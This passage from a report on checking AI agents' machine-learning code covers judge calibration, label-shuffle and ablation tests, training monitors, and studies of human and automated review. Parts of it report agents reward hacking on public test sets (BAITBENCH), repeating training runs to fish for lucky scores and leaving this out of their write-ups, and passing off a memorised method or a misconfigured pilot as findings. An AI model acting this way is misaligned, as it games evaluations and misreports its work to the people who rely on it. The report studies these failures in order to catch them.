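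Current models still miss many faults and report some that don't exist, even when several check one another. Neither benchmark tests whether a trained model suits its data, since pull request reviewers mostly need to determine whether a change will break something.

### Calibrating judges against experts

Databricks, which sells data and machine-learning software, has tested model reviewers on machine-learning work. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code* (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues) describes nine model judges for notebooks written by Genie Code, the company's agent. Each judge grades one aspect, such as feature engineering, model training or the choice of metrics, as 1 (bad), 2 (average) or 3 (good). Databricks is evaluating its own product here, and the paper also promotes MemAlign, the method used to calibrate the judges.

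Human experts graded 50 notebooks with the same rubrics and gave a short reason for each grade. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert's, was 0.10 or less on four aspects but 0.68 on model training. If the judge was never off by more than one grade, an error of 0.68 means it disagreed with the expert on about two notebooks in three. The judges tended to be too generous, and they missed training procedures that ran but made no sense. They did worst on some of the aspects closest to adequacy.

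MemAlign calibrates the judge without retraining the model. It turns the experts' comments into general guidelines and stores cases that the judge graded wrongly. For each new notebook, the judge's prompt includes the guidelines and the most similar stored cases. The researchers divided the 50 notebooks into four parts and graded each part with a judge calibrated on the other three, so no judge was tested on notebooks whose expert grades had been used to calibrate it.

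| Aspect | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 74% |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | 78% |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 89% |

These were the only three statistically significant improvements among the nine aspects. The stored cases were essential. With the guidelines alone, the error on missing data did not fall, and the error of the experiment-logging judge, which had been accurate, rose from 0.062 to 0.396.

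The reductions in error are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Many notebooks have no missing data to fill in, so the judge that grades this step had fewer than 50 to grade. Its error fell from 0.474 to 0.053, which would result if one-grade disagreements fell from 9 to 1 in 19 notebooks. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 notebooks from the 50, with repeats allowed. Because each sample was twice as large as the original set, the intervals are about 30% too narrow.

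Nosov and colleagues also do not compare the calibrated judges with a baseline that always gives the same grade. If experts gave nearly every notebook a 2 for model training, a judge could reach a low error by learning to answer 2, without getting any better at recognising bad training. A team that copies the method should calculate that baseline's error and include enough bad notebooks in its labelled examples to show whether the judge can recognise them.

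Calibration also depends on the experts agreeing. On data exploration, where the experts' grades varied most, the judge's error rose by 0.13 after calibration, although this could be due to chance.

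## Tests that settle what reading cannot

An experiment can often settle a disagreement between reviewers about a script. A reviewer can ask for a run whose result is predictable if the script is sound, even when there are no tests like those that checked reviewers' fixes to short functions.

| Experiment | What goes in | Expected result | What a surprise suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The whole script, with the labels in random order | No better than a constant guess | The code lets test labels reach the model |
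| Fit a tiny sample | A few varied training rows | An almost perfect score on those rows | Training is broken, or the model cannot form the pattern |
| Remove one component | The same script without one column or step | A somewhat lower score | No change: the component adds nothing. A collapse: it may contain the answer |
| Change the random seed | The same script with new starting weights or a new split | Similar scores | The reported gain may be luck |
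| Run a simple baseline | The same data and a cheap model | A lower score than the agent's | The complex model adds little |
| Score on fresh data | The finished model and rows the agent never saw | About the same score | The gain was specific to the old test set |

### Shuffling the labels

A label shuffle keeps every row's features and reassigns the labels at random. The features then carry no information about the labels, so a sound script should do no better than guessing. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, noted that computational biologists already used the test widely.

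Suppose an agent reports 85% accuracy on a dataset with 10,000 columns, two equally common classes and 200 rows, 50 of them held out for testing. After a reviewer shuffles the labels, a sound script should score about 50%, give or take 7 points. A script that picks its 25 best columns before splitting the data will score about 76%, as in the scikit-learn example, where the labels were random from the start. One shuffled run is enough to show that the script can produce most of its 35-point gain over chance from noise. It does not show how much real signal the data contains, because the effects of real and spurious patterns do not simply add up.

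The shuffled-label test catches leaks that the code creates, because the code recreates them from the shuffled labels. It misses leaks already in the data, because shuffling breaks the link between the leaking column and the label. The table assumes two equally common classes.

| Fault | Score after the shuffle | Revealed? |
|---|---|---|
| Columns chosen before the split | 76% in the example above | Yes |
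| One test row in five also used for training, and memorised | 60% | Yes |
| Best of 50 independent versions chosen on 400 test rows | About 56% | Only if the whole search is repeated |
| Several rows from each person, on both sides of the split | About 50% | Only if each person's rows keep a common label |
| A column that contains the answer, such as the refund | About 50% | No |

The third row is why *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends rerunning the entire analysis, including preprocessing and selection. The fourth row needs a different shuffle. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes one that gives all of a person's records the same shuffled label. A model that has learned to recognise people rather than the disease will still score well with these labels.

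Whether a score is no better than guessing depends on the metric. In the customer script, accuracy would be high even after a shuffle, so the reviewer should use balanced error rate. It also depends on how many people the data covers. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on models that read brain recordings, reports that scores from 100 shuffles of one dataset averaged 0.502 and typically varied by 0.010. On another task, where the researchers shuffled the diagnoses of whole participants, scores averaged 0.503 but varied by 0.073. A single shuffled score of 0.57 would therefore be a warning sign in the first case but within the usual variation in the second.

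A shuffled score reliably above chance does not always indicate a flaw in the code. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), repeating model selection within each shuffle raised the average shuffled score by 0.044, although the selection used only training data.

### Why a significant result does not rule out leakage

Researchers often use the shuffled scores for something else, which is to check that the real score is higher than chance would explain. If k of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then:

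> p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

On the first brain-recording dataset, the model scored 0.793 with the real labels and lower with each of the 100 shuffled sets, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The model had therefore found a real link between the recordings and the labels. But a refund column is also linked to cancellation, so a model that used it to predict cancellation would get an equally small p.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) measured how often real signal can be mistaken for leakage in a faster version of the label-shuffling test, which trains the model once and shuffles the labels against its fixed predictions. On simulated data with real signal and no leakage, the result was significant in 84% of runs, and in every run once the data had 1,000 rows. The faster version also cannot show whether the code leaks, because the model never trains on the shuffled labels.

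Retraining for each of 200 shuffles would have raised the computing time for the study's 9,000 datasets from about 75 minutes to over 100 hours. A reviewer who only wants to know whether one script has a serious leak needs far fewer shuffles. Retraining on three or four would expose the 76% script. The reviewer can use a sample of the rows, because choosing columns too early does more damage when there are fewer rows.

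A reviewer can also test the agent itself. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on the real data and on noise, then comparing how strongly it answers yes to the research question each time. If the two sets of answers largely overlap, a positive conclusion about the real data may have no basis in that data, however good the code looks.

### Fitting a tiny sample

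A working model with enough capacity should be able to memorise a handful of training rows. For the staircase light, four correct log entries are enough for this test, one for each combination of switches. The linear classifier without the product column will always get at least one wrong. A run of a few seconds therefore shows that the model is unsuitable, even though its code contains no mistake.

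The rows must be chosen carefully. If there are more columns than rows, a linear model can usually fit any labels. If two rows have identical features but different labels, no model can fit both. Success proves only that the model can memorise, as the large network in the subscription example did.

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) planted 17 kinds of coding fault in 103 working neural networks to measure what share of the faults the test catches. A network passed if its loss fell by at least 10% within 100 training steps on one small batch, a much weaker requirement than an exact fit. The test caught 24% of the planted faults and raised almost no false alarms. The torchtest2 library, which runs 18 checks on one batch, caught 78%.

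| Planted fault | Tiny sample | All 18 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 89% | 96% |
| Invalid gradients | 98% | 96% |
| Half of an input's features never reach the model | 8% | 96% |
| A layer that the network never uses | 0% | 96% |
| Examples in a batch affect each other's predictions | 0% | 65% |

Training on a tiny sample misses the last three faults because the loss still falls. To find the last one, a reviewer can replace one example in the batch and see whether the predictions for the others change. This check exposed a fault in GCViT, a published image model whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch.

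The full set of checks takes about a second on a typical model, so there is little reason to skip them. However, they cover only the model and one or a few training steps. Gwardys reviewed 18 real training errors that other researchers had published and judged that such checks could catch only three. Most of the others were in the surrounding code, such as a missing gradient reset in the training loop.

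### Rules that healthy training runs obey

Those 18 errors came from the TrainCheck project, which looks for faults while a model trains. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, designed it to learn its rules from programs that are believed to work, such as official tutorials:

1. TrainCheck records the function calls in these programs and the changes to the model and optimiser.
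2. It proposes rules by filling in general templates. One template is that a certain event must happen during a certain call, which gives the rule that each optimiser step must change the model's weights. Another is that certain calls must come in a fixed order, such as resetting the gradients before computing new ones.
3. It tests each proposed rule against the records. If some cases break the rule, it looks for a condition that separates them from the cases that obey.
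4. It keeps the rule together with its condition, or drops the rule if it finds none.

When someone trains a new model, TrainCheck reports any violation of a rule whose condition applies.

A rule needs conditions that specify when it applies, as a fault in the training of the language model BLOOM-176B shows. The training program split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small ones. The copies should have stayed identical, but they drifted apart because the optimiser limited the size of the gradients on only one GPU. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the fault for ten days. A rule that weights must match across GPUs would have caught it, but that rule is false for split layers. In the records, 38 cases broke the rule for each one that obeyed it. TrainCheck used a run on just two GPUs to find that the rule applies only to layers that are not split.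 When the fault was reproduced, TrainCheck flagged it one training step after it took effect.

The researchers reproduced 20 real errors of this kind. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one training step of the cause, whereas monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size together detected two. *TTrace* (2025) likewise warns that faulty runs can have much the same loss and gradient curves as correct ones. In one of the two errors TrainCheck missed, the trainer miscounted its steps and stopped early. TrainCheck also helped find six previously undiagnosed errors.

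TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when its rules came from five or six similar programs. A user may still have many reports to sort through, because one fault can break many rules. In one of the newly diagnosed cases, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, 52 of them related to the fault. It reported many of the rest because the program never called a function that its model did not need.

How well TrainCheck detects errors depends on the examples it learns its rules from. Rules from two other configurations of the same program caught 91% of the detectable errors on average, compared with 76% for rules from five randomly chosen tutorials. An agent's earlier runs could be a good source if those runs were healthy. TrainCheck adds less than 2% to the running time of most realistic jobs, but it checks only whether training works as intended, not whether the model suits the task.

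### Can agents repair these faults?

Li and colleagues built SilentTrain Bench, released in October 2026, from TrainCheck's published errors and the histories of public code. It has ten tasks, each with a program that runs but performs worse than it should. An agent has to write a patch and is scored on whether the patch restores the performance.

Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmark and revised it to make it harder, but after five rounds it still scored above 92 out of 100 on its own tasks. The researchers then continued the project twice, once without help and once with instructions from a person. The instructions were to use jobs lasting several hours, supply complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade patches by how the repaired program behaved.

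| Model repairing the code | Benchmark built without guidance | Benchmark built with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Short, familiar faults are evidently easy for these models to repair, but the same kind of fault is much harder to repair inside a full project. A model judge objected to one version because two of its tasks involved well-known mistakes, one of them a missing gradient reset, that the models had probably memorised.

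The exact scores are uncertain because each model tried each of the ten tasks only once. From the versions that passed their quality checks, the researchers also selected the one on which Muse Spark scored lowest, which tends to exaggerate that version's difficulty. But the selection did not depend on Nemotron's scores, and Nemotron's score fell the most. None of the three is a leading model, so the best current agents may do better. But every agent had the information that its program contained a fault, which a reviewer normally lacks. A reviewer who receives a patch for a silent fault should ask for the scores before and after the patch.

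### Removing a component and changing the seed

Removing one column at a time can expose the refund column that a label shuffle misses. If the customer model's score on a suitable metric falls from 99% to 70% without `final_refund`, the reviewer has reason to check that column. However, a legitimate column can matter that much too, as either switch does for the staircase light. The test can also miss a leak that two columns share, since the model will rely on whichever one remains.

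Korkmaz used this method to explain a suspicious gap between two analyses of 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The analyses predicted three-year survival from gene activity and were measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient from one class above a random patient from the other, so random guessing gives 0.5. Each row changes one thing from the row above.

| Version | AUC |
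|---|---|
| Tests on whole studies left out of training, uses 100 selected genes | 0.610 |
| Uses all 2,000 genes | 0.682 |
| Splits samples at random, ignoring which study they came from | 0.717 |
| Adds three columns designed to leak | 0.810 |

The leaking columns added 0.093 of the 0.200 difference between the first and last versions, though this figure could change if the steps came in another order. Another 0.072 came from dropping a gene filter that was hurting the model. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might blame leakage for the whole difference.

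Such comparisons are useful only if the differences are larger than those between random seeds. Suppose a new component raises accuracy by 1 point, and changing the seed typically moves any score by 1 point. With one run of each version, the measured difference is typically off by 1.4 points, so a 1-point gain could easily be chance. With eight runs of each, the error shrinks to 0.5 points, and the same gain is just distinguishable from chance. This requires 16 runs, which is easy for logistic regression but impractical for a model that takes a day to train.

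Using the same data splits for both versions reduces the noise. If a component makes no difference, the version with it will still score higher in all five paired runs about 3% of the time. Korkmaz's software gives no significance test for fewer than five pairs and recommends 20. On the cancer data, the leaking version scored higher in all 20 pairs, by 0.14 to 0.21.

### Fresh held-out data

All of these experiments use data the agent already has. Testing on rows it has never seen is more direct. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on three kinds of artificial tabular task. Each had an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. In two of the kinds, an agent could exploit overlap between the training and public test data or predict honestly from the features. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so the best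 honest accuracy was 50%, a known ceiling like the one in Luo and colleagues' leakage tests.

Model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the instructions lowered the average by only 6.2 points. Newer models may behave differently.

The gap between public and hidden scores was much larger for runs judged to be hacking than for the others. In the coin-flip task, the median drop in accuracy was 25 points for the hacking runs and half a point for the rest. In the numerical tasks, the median rise in the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.005 for the hacking runs and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, which makes this agreement less impressive. Prasad and colleagues treat it as a check on consistency,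 not as independent proof.

A small gap between public and hidden scores is normal, and about 70% of the runs that the judges cleared did slightly worse on the hidden data. A large gap shows that a gain is not genuine, but it does not show that the agent meant to cheat. The smallest public test sets had only 20 rows. If their labels were coin flips, an agent that made ten unrelated sets of guesses and kept the best would score about 67% on average. The judges were instructed to count this kind of overfitting as reward hacking too.

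The hidden data exposed the fault because the researchers had removed the shortcut from it. If a team sets aside a random tenth of its own table, the shortcut stays in the test data. For example, if the table has a refund column, the held-out rows will have it too, and the model will score 99% on both the training rows and the held-out rows. To expose the fault, the team has to record what it knows about current customers, predict who will leave, and wait a month to check.

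Even a careful split can leave related rows in both the training and test data. With whole studies held out, Korkmaz still found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical cancer samples divided between the two. The count depends on the similarity threshold, and Korkmaz does not think these pairs inflated the score in this case. *Model validation in machine learning* advises matching the test to the claim, so a model meant for new hospitals needs test data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. If an agent sees its score on the held-out data after every attempt and keeps revising, the team will soon need new held-out data.

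## What human reviewers add and where they fall short

People still do much of the work of choosing which experiment to run on a script and deciding what the result means for the task. They also judge matters that no test covers, such as whether a finding is worth reporting. In several studies from 2026, people graded work by agents that do well on automatic tests, which gives an idea of what human review adds.

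### Grading agents like employees

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

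In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how models scored on the rubric items Epoch would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier items.

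In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who compared the report with the logs would have found that the 22% figure was correct. To find the mistake in Astra's interpretation, someone had to ask why so many answers were blank.

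Epoch published results for newer models on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Grading by hand separated two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

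In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference and the reliance on first attempts may be connected, since an agent that overrates its first draft has little reason to revise it. The human grades make the self-preference easier to establish, but only for one organisation's tasks and tastes.

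The highest average rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. If the two rounds are comparable, models are quickly learning to meet many of the criteria that people had to enforce. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

### Checking a claimed discovery

People can also check whether an agent's reported improvement is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of refining an already trained language model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

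Both models reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Both acknowledged the problem in their logs, where Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

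Even on a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, and it made training much slower. When the researchers compared methods at similar running times and counted only the gain that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Rerunning the code would not have led to these corrections, because someone first had to decide that running time mattered and that repeated runs did not count as a new method.

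GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score on the same task, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra based its method on a partial version of SDPO but never mentioned SDPO. The researchers noticed that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO" and concluded that most of its score came from memory. Someone who read only the write-up could have credited Astra with a discovery.

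The study covers only one task, and Owen and Bye do not report whether a model reviewer with the same logs would have caught the same problems. A model that reads the whole record should be able to notice a remark as explicit as Fable 5's. The study is therefore stronger evidence that such claims need checking than that the checker must be human.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared automatic tests with human judgement. Its first comparison, in August 2025, covered one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. METR's staff reviewed four of the model's changes that had passed the tests and found none ready to merge.

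The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests. Four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of these problems. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted some time earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

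The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The table shows how much lower the models scored with the maintainers than on the tests, averaged over the five models.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accepted by maintainers, unadjusted | 34.9 |
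| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted | 24.2 |
| At least 80% of the way to acceptable, unadjusted | 23.8 |
| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 |

These figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the patches that passed the tests. The third row uses a looser standard to allow for maintainers being fussy about final details. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but a large gap remained between the test results and the maintainers' judgments.

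The gap still overstates how often the code did the wrong thing. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, faults that a semantic reviewer should find. They rejected others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in this second category.

METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents. The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

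### How often experts agree

The 68% also measures how often one expert repeats another's approval. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 47 patches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Across that range, a model with an unadjusted score of 34% would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

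The maintainers' working conditions may have raised or lowered the rate. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and they were judging old patches by current standards, which may have made them stricter. They may also have recognised some patches that the project had already accepted, which could have made them more lenient. The figure also doesn't measure how often experts agree that a patch is bad, since someone had already judged every human patch in the sample good enough.

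Machine-learning researchers disagree about their own field's work too. For the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the organisers sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have disagreed on about 38%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. Deciding whether to accept a paper involves taste as well as correctness, and experts may agree more often on a narrow question such as whether test rows reached the training data. They still make mistakes on such questions, as some of the first labels in Yang and colleagues' notebook study showed.

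Disagreement between experts limits how well any reviewer can appear to perform. Suppose two experts give opposite verdicts on 20% of scripts. On those scripts, a model reviewer can agree with only one of them, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%. A team that calibrates a model reviewer on expert labels should therefore have two experts label some of the same scripts independently. Otherwise, the team cannot tell whether a reviewer that matches one expert 85% of the time is making mistakes or has nearly reached the limit.

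### Reviewing with a model's help

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early experiment in combining people and models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise ChatGPT's answers, mainly code. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and then described them as if they had just found them.

On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it reported more problems that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false reports, so in that experiment people mostly improved precision.

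The models in that study are several generations old, and contractors reading short answers are unlike specialists who know a dataset. But the division of labour is still common. How much human time it takes depends on how many false alarms the model raises. Luo and colleagues' reviewer would flag about 35 of 100 projects if only 10 were faulty. The experts in Zhuge and colleagues' study spent about half an hour per project on small development tasks. At that rate, a person would need about 18 hours to check the 35.

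That person would still miss the two faulty projects the model had passed. To find faulty projects like these, people also have to review a random sample of the work the model accepted. The model's confident explanation of an imaginary bug may also persuade a reviewer to change correct code.

### More code for each reviewer

Human review takes time that many teams do not have, while an agent can write another change in minutes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a finding that developers at Google spend about an hour on average guiding each change from submission to final approval, not counting the time spent writing it.

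LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half of the respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. A team with 25% more pull requests, each 20% longer, would have 50% more code to review. If the same reviewers worked the same hours, they would have a third less time for each line.

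| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
| Reviewers understand the intent but not every detail | 58% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivery | 45% |
| Reviews have become slower since adopting AI | 38% |
| Reviews have become faster since adopting AI | 25% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
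| Reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes tests | 11% |

The first two rows together suggest that a rule requiring human approval does not ensure that reviewers understand the code well enough to find subtle faults, even if they look at nearly every change. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if customers believe that human reviewers are overloaded. The answers are opinions rather than measurements, and only 325 people completed the survey. With a sample of that size, chance can move a percentage by about 5 points, and a bias in who chose to answer could move it further.

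Public records provide a check on the survey. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified about 249,000 AI-written pull requests that received at least one AI review. In about 45,000 of these, or 18%, one identifiable product wrote the code and a different one reviewed it. Those 45,000 were only 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests the researchers identified, so review by a different product is still rare on GitHub. In these cases, the median wait for the first review was 1.2 minutes.

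*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so agents may not be the cause.

The comparison subtracts one group's change from the other's. Suppose the share of code changes approved without comment rose from 40% to 52% where agents were active and from 40% to 51% elsewhere. The estimated effect of agents would be 12 − 11, or 1 percentage point, whereas someone who studied only the first group would have attributed all 12 points to agents. In Awan's actual data, the only large effect associated with agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing also improved slightly.

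The control group makes this stronger evidence about the cause than the survey is. However, developers in repositories with no visible agents may have used AI privately, in which case the subtraction would remove part of AI's effect along with the general trend. Whatever the cause, reviews did become more permissive, so human approval may mean less than it did a few years ago. Longer descriptions may not help if reviewers read them instead of the code.

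### When the fault is in the data

METR's comparisons, the LeadDev survey and Awan's study all concern general software. Their findings about limited time and attention probably apply to machine-learning code too, since the same kinds of people review it under the same pressure. Their acceptance and rejection rates are less likely to apply. Even METR's patches to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, differ from experiments. A maintainer can often work out the correct output of a library function, but nobody knows in advance what a new model should score.

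A machine-learning fault may also be invisible in the code. A software engineer has no reason to object to the refund column in the customer script if nothing in the project records when the company pays refunds. A colleague from the billing department could spot the problem in a minute from a list of column names, even if they can't read Python.

A team can often learn more from an expert by asking a specific question than by sending the whole script. Useful questions include when each column is recorded, whether several rows can describe the same person, and which mistakes would do serious harm. The answers also apply to every later script that uses the same data.

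Reviewers of experiments also need to know where to look closely. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. Kerner quotes CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, who advises sending changes in areas such as payments and access rights to an engineer responsible for that area. In an experiment, the equivalent would be any change to the labels, data split, metric or feature list. One changed line there may matter more than a hundred new lines of plotting code. A reviewer who understands the intent of a data-cleaning step but skips its details could easily miss that it drops the time of day from the bicycle-hire data.

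Few teams can tell how well their human reviewers do this. Only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said they track no review metrics. Tracking is harder for machine learning, because a model trained on the wrong metric does not crash, and its users may never learn that a better model was possible. A team can instead plant known faults in a few scripts, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the faults its reviewers find and how many sound scripts they reject. This would give the team the same two error rates for its human reviewers as for its model reviewers.

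## Review as a gate in an automated pipeline

A team that knows how often a reviewer accepts faulty code and how often it rejects sound code can work out what will happen if a pipeline acts on the verdicts without human approval. A wrong verdict in a written review wastes some of the reader's time. In a gate, a false acceptance lets later work build on a faulty program, and a false rejection can lead an agent to change a sound one. The damage also depends on whether the pipeline blocks the code, rewrites it, sends it back to the agent or only logs the verdict.

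### How existing systems act on a verdict

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle-competition agent with two built-in model reviewers. The first checks every script for data leakage before it runs. The system prompts a model to copy out the preprocessing code and report whether it leaks data. If it does, the system prompts again for a corrected version and pastes that into the script. In one example, a script filled in missing ages with the median of the training and test passengers combined, and the corrected version used the training passengers only.

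In another example, an agent worked without this check in a competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship vanished. Its refinements raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The agent had built features from the column it was supposed to predict. This is only one competition, and Nam and colleagues do not report how many leaks the checker misses or how often it rewrites sound code.

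MLE-STAR's second reviewer compares the first script with the task description and rewrites the script if it doesn't use some of the data. In a materials competition, the agent had loaded the main table but not the files describing the crystals' geometry. Adding those files lowered the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559. The reviewer's prompt forbids `try` and `except`, which can hide a failed experiment behind a placeholder, so a file that won't load stops the program. The reviewer runs only once, so it would not detect a later version that dropped the files again.

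*DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's verdict to decide whether an agent should keep working. The model receives the user's question, the plan, the code and its output, and returns "sufficient" or "insufficient". If the verdict is "insufficient", another model either adds a step to the plan or discards the plan from the faulty step onwards. The researchers discard faulty steps instead of patching them because patched steps often became too complicated and the model flagged them again. The loop also ends after a fixed number of rounds, so a finished analysis has not necessarily been judged sufficient.

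*AutoML-Agent* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) describes a system that starts checking before any code exists. A manager agent first asks the user for clarification if the request is invalid. Other agents then simulate several plans by prompting, without running anything. The manager picks the best plan, and another agent writes and debugs the code. The paper reports that verification between the stages improved results.

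Rejecting a bad plan at this point takes little compute, but a simulated result is only a prediction. Le et al. (2026), who propose a competing system, object that the finished pipeline can still fail when it runs. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 similar systems in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*. Twenty tried to check intermediate steps in some way, but none measured the soundness of each decision separately from the final score.

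*Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system in which agents think up questions about live data, write code to answer them and publish the results as dashboards. A verification agent checks the code's syntax, libraries and data format, and runs the code if it has sample data. It rejects code with errors, which can go back for another attempt, and passes code that has only warnings. The paper's sample report has the status "VALIDATED", with true for the syntax and format checks, false for the runtime check and an empty list of issues. A reader can't tell from "false" whether the run failed or never took place.

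The paper's demonstration counts 74,880 events in New York's parks by month and weekday. A program that used the date each event was entered instead of the date it took place could pass the syntax and format checks but still show the wrong seasonal pattern. Rossiello and Subramanian list checking for statistical validity as an open problem.

| Validator | What it examines | When | What a bad verdict triggers |
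|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR: leakage | Preprocessing code | Before every run | A model rewrites the code |
| MLE-STAR: unused data | First script and task description | Once | A model rewrites the script |
| DS-STAR | Question, plan, code and output | After each step of the plan | The agent adds or replaces steps |
| AutoML-Agent | Request, simulated plans and code | Between stages | The agent revises its work or asks the user |
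| Analytics system | Syntax, libraries, format and sometimes a run | Before the dashboard | The agent writes new code |

The plain linear classifier for the staircase light would pass both of MLE-STAR's checks and all of the analytics system's checks, even though it does not suit the task.

### What passes through the gate

Suppose agents submit 1,000 programs, of which 200 are faulty. The reviewer has a recall of 50% and wrongly rejects 10% of sound programs.

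| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The gate lowers the share of faulty programs from 20% to 12.2% (100 of 820). It also rejects 80 sound programs, 44% of all rejections, so an agent that responds to every rejection will spend nearly half its effort on sound code.

Now suppose the agent may submit each program up to three times. If it resubmits a faulty program without repairing it, perhaps with tidier comments, and each review is independent, the chance that at least one review accepts it is:

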